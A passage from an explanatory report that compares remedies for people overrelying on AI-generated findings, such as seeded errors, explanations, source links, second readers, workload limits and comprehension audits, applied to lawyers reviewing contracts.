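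Seeding takes up reviewers' time, and the software must restore every answer it has altered, because a seeded error left in the final report would be worse than no test at all. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed seeded errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that an employer could reuse such monitoring data to judge performance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure. A lawyer who learns what seeded errors look like could become very good at finding them without getting better at finding other errors. Threat-image projection and the search experiments both use pictures, so it is unclear how well seeding would work on contracts.

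### Explanations and warnings

When a tool explains its answers, people can take the explanation as a sign that the answer is right. The 8% figure in the meal experiment came from participants who had explanations. These described how the suggested replacements compared in carbohydrates and flavour, which did not help participants notice that the AI had overlooked an ingredient. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate a language model's accuracy. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that users making medical decisions thought for longer when they disagreed with an explained recommendation, but it also cites evidence that explanations can make people less vigilant.

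The effort of checking may account for much of the disagreement. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An experiment on correcting spelling and grammar, reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, fits this pattern, since a reader can check an explanation of a grammar mistake almost immediately. Both partial and full explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, and full ones reduced it more.

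By this reasoning, an explanation is unlikely to help with the exception on page 3, because checking for it takes nearly as much work as reviewing the contract without the tool.

A warning takes even less effort to add. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found that warning people about possible inaccuracies improved their detection of made-up content without significantly reducing their belief in genuine content. This is useful evidence about false statements, but the effect may fade when the same warning appears on every screen for months. A general warning also doesn't indicate what the tool left out.

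### Links to the source

Links to source passages make checking easier, and one small experiment suggests that they can help a great deal when the AI's findings are wrong. In *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), people answered questions about medical notes using AI-written summaries. When they pointed at a phrase in the summary, the software highlighted the matching passage in the note. Where the summary contradicted the note or added something to it, correct answers rose from 12.5% without the links to 70% with them. Where the summary was accurate, they rose from 75% to 90%, which could be due to chance. People also answered faster with the links.

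The analysis covered only 20 people, and the notes were about 300 words long. Experts judged only 129 of the 159 links completely correct. Even so, the gain was so large that some real benefit seems likely.

The researchers didn't test omissions. Each link starts from something in the summary, so a fact the summary leaves out has no link. This is a serious gap if most errors are omissions. *One note in three* (2026) reports that in published audits of AI tools that write clinical notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors.

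*Traceable Text* does include a feature that could help. Holding down a key highlights every source passage that the summary uses and leaves the rest plain. In a short note with a 150-word summary, the plain parts might be worth reading, but in a forty-page contract, nearly everything would be plain, including the sentence on page 3.

Some evidence suggests that omissions are not especially hard for people to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. Without help, the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of factual errors, so they missed most of both. But a message to a patient is short, and a doctor may know what it should contain, so the gap between the two catch rates is probably larger for contracts.

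### Second reviewers

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. In the flight simulations, two students who watched the same automated aid did no better than one. But second readers did help in breast screening studies combined by Taylor and Potts (2008) in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*. When clinics had a procedure for settling disagreements, a second reader raised the cancer detection rate by about 2% to 15%, and the clinics recalled fewer women for further tests.

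That is a modest gain for up to twice the reading time, though it may be well worth it for cancer. Both readers look at the whole image, and a second lawyer would likewise be most useful if she read the whole contract without seeing the tool's answer or the first lawyer's decision.

Another option is to give the two people different jobs. Gaube and colleagues describe layers of oversight in which one person corrects individual outputs and another looks for patterns across many of them. The second person might notice that the tool has never reported an exception located in a definition, which no one could tell from a single contract. Gaube and colleagues propose this arrangement but don't test it.

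### Breaks, workload and accountability

If reviewers become less attentive during a session, breaks and rotation should help. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016) reports a very large trial of a related idea in English breast screening. Two people read each batch of mammograms, usually in the same order, so both might be tired when they reach the last ones. In one group of the trial, the second reader went through the batch in the opposite order.

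The trial included almost 1.2 million women. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also found no sign of the expected fall in detection as a batch went on. Because batches were fairly short and readers set their own pace, the trial doesn't rule out a benefit from breaks. But lawyers also set their own pace, so rotation alone probably won't help a company much.

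Workload limits could matter more because they determine how much a reviewer has time to read. A lawyer who has to finish 40 contracts in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, too little time to read a 40-page one. A limit of four a day would give her two hours for each, but the company would need ten times as many lawyers for the same work. Experiments on document reviewers don't seem to have tested where to set such a limit, or whether people would use the extra time to read more of each document.

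The early experiments with students and pilots gave mixed evidence on accountability. Mitchell and colleagues also propose that employers stop rewarding reviewers for volume, and that nobody should review output whose approval would benefit them. Both proposals are sensible, but they too are untested on document review.

### Comprehension audits

A newer paper, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), proposes testing whether people understand the AI-assisted work they approve. The proposal is for companies that use AI to build more advanced AI. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, study it, and then call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, where they would have to explain the work without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work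 until they had fixed the problem.

Nobody has run such an audit, and the proposal's two example cases are fictional. The researchers did analyse code reviews in public AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with traces of AI use and by 54% for other changes. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention to each line, but comment counts don't measure reviewers' understanding or show that an audit would improve it.

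The researchers propose a pilot with 22 audits. If one in ten pieces of work would fail, the pilot would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and about 150 hours of staff time. The researchers acknowledge that if the pilot found no problems, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were ineffective.

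A version of this test for contract review could be much cheaper. An auditor could ask the lawyer how much the buyer would recover if the supplier leaked customer data, and which parts of the contract determine the answer. The auditor would first have to read the contract without using the tool's summary. If the summary wrongly gave the answer as "twelve months' fees", an auditor who had relied on it would accept that answer as correct.

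### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Errors it could address | Strength of evidence | Setting tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Wrong findings, and missing ones if people read widely first | Good for first judgments, mixed for final ones | Meals, criminal cases, short workplace documents | Reviewers' time, and some lost benefit from correct answers |
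| Practice with tool failures | The kinds that people practise on | One small experiment, which mainly measured checking | Simulated process control | Collecting realistic failures |
| Seeded errors | The kinds that the company plants | Good in the laboratory, limited in the field | Visual search, airport security | Setting up, removing and reviewing the errors |
| Explanations | Wrong findings that are easy to check | Mixed, with harm in some tests | Meals, text correction, medicine | Possible excess trust |
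| Warnings | Wrong findings | One experiment | AI-written text | Very low |
| Links to source passages | Wrong findings | Large effect in one small experiment | Medical notes | Making accurate links |
| Second reviewer | Both, if the second person reads independently | Modest benefit in medicine, none for crews sharing an aid | Breast screening, flight simulation | Up to twice the labour |
| Rotation and breaks | Errors due to tiredness | Mixed; changing the reading order had no effect | Dial watching, breast screening | Scheduling |
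| Workload limits | Both | Little direct evidence | – | More staff |
| Accountability | Both | Mixed | Flight simulation | Low, apart from checking the reviewers' work |
| Comprehension audits | Approval without understanding | None yet | – | About 45 auditor hours each in the proposed pilot |

The evidence for practice with failures, for seeded errors and for second readers comes from process control, visual search and medicine. None of it shows how much these remedies would help lawyers catch errors when they review contracts.

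### Which steps would expose the exception on page 3

A source link would lead the lawyer to confirm the tool's incomplete answer, as would a colleague who followed the same link. Writing down her own answer first may not help either if the form asks only "What is the liability cap?", because she would turn to clause 14 and write "twelve months' fees". The file would then contain matching answers from her and the tool, apparently reached independently.

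If she read the whole contract before seeing the tool's answer, she would come across the exception. But reading 300 contracts at two hours each would take 600 hours, and she could still read page 3 without connecting it to liability. A question such as "Which provisions, anywhere in the contract, change how much the buyer could recover after a data leak?" would improve her chances of catching the exception. Training that included a similar failure would give her a reason to take that question seriously.

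A faster compromise is for her to read only the definitions in each contract, looking for anything that affects liability. If that took ten minutes per contract, 300 contracts would take 50 hours. She would have a good chance of finding the exception on page 3, but would miss one in a pricing schedule.
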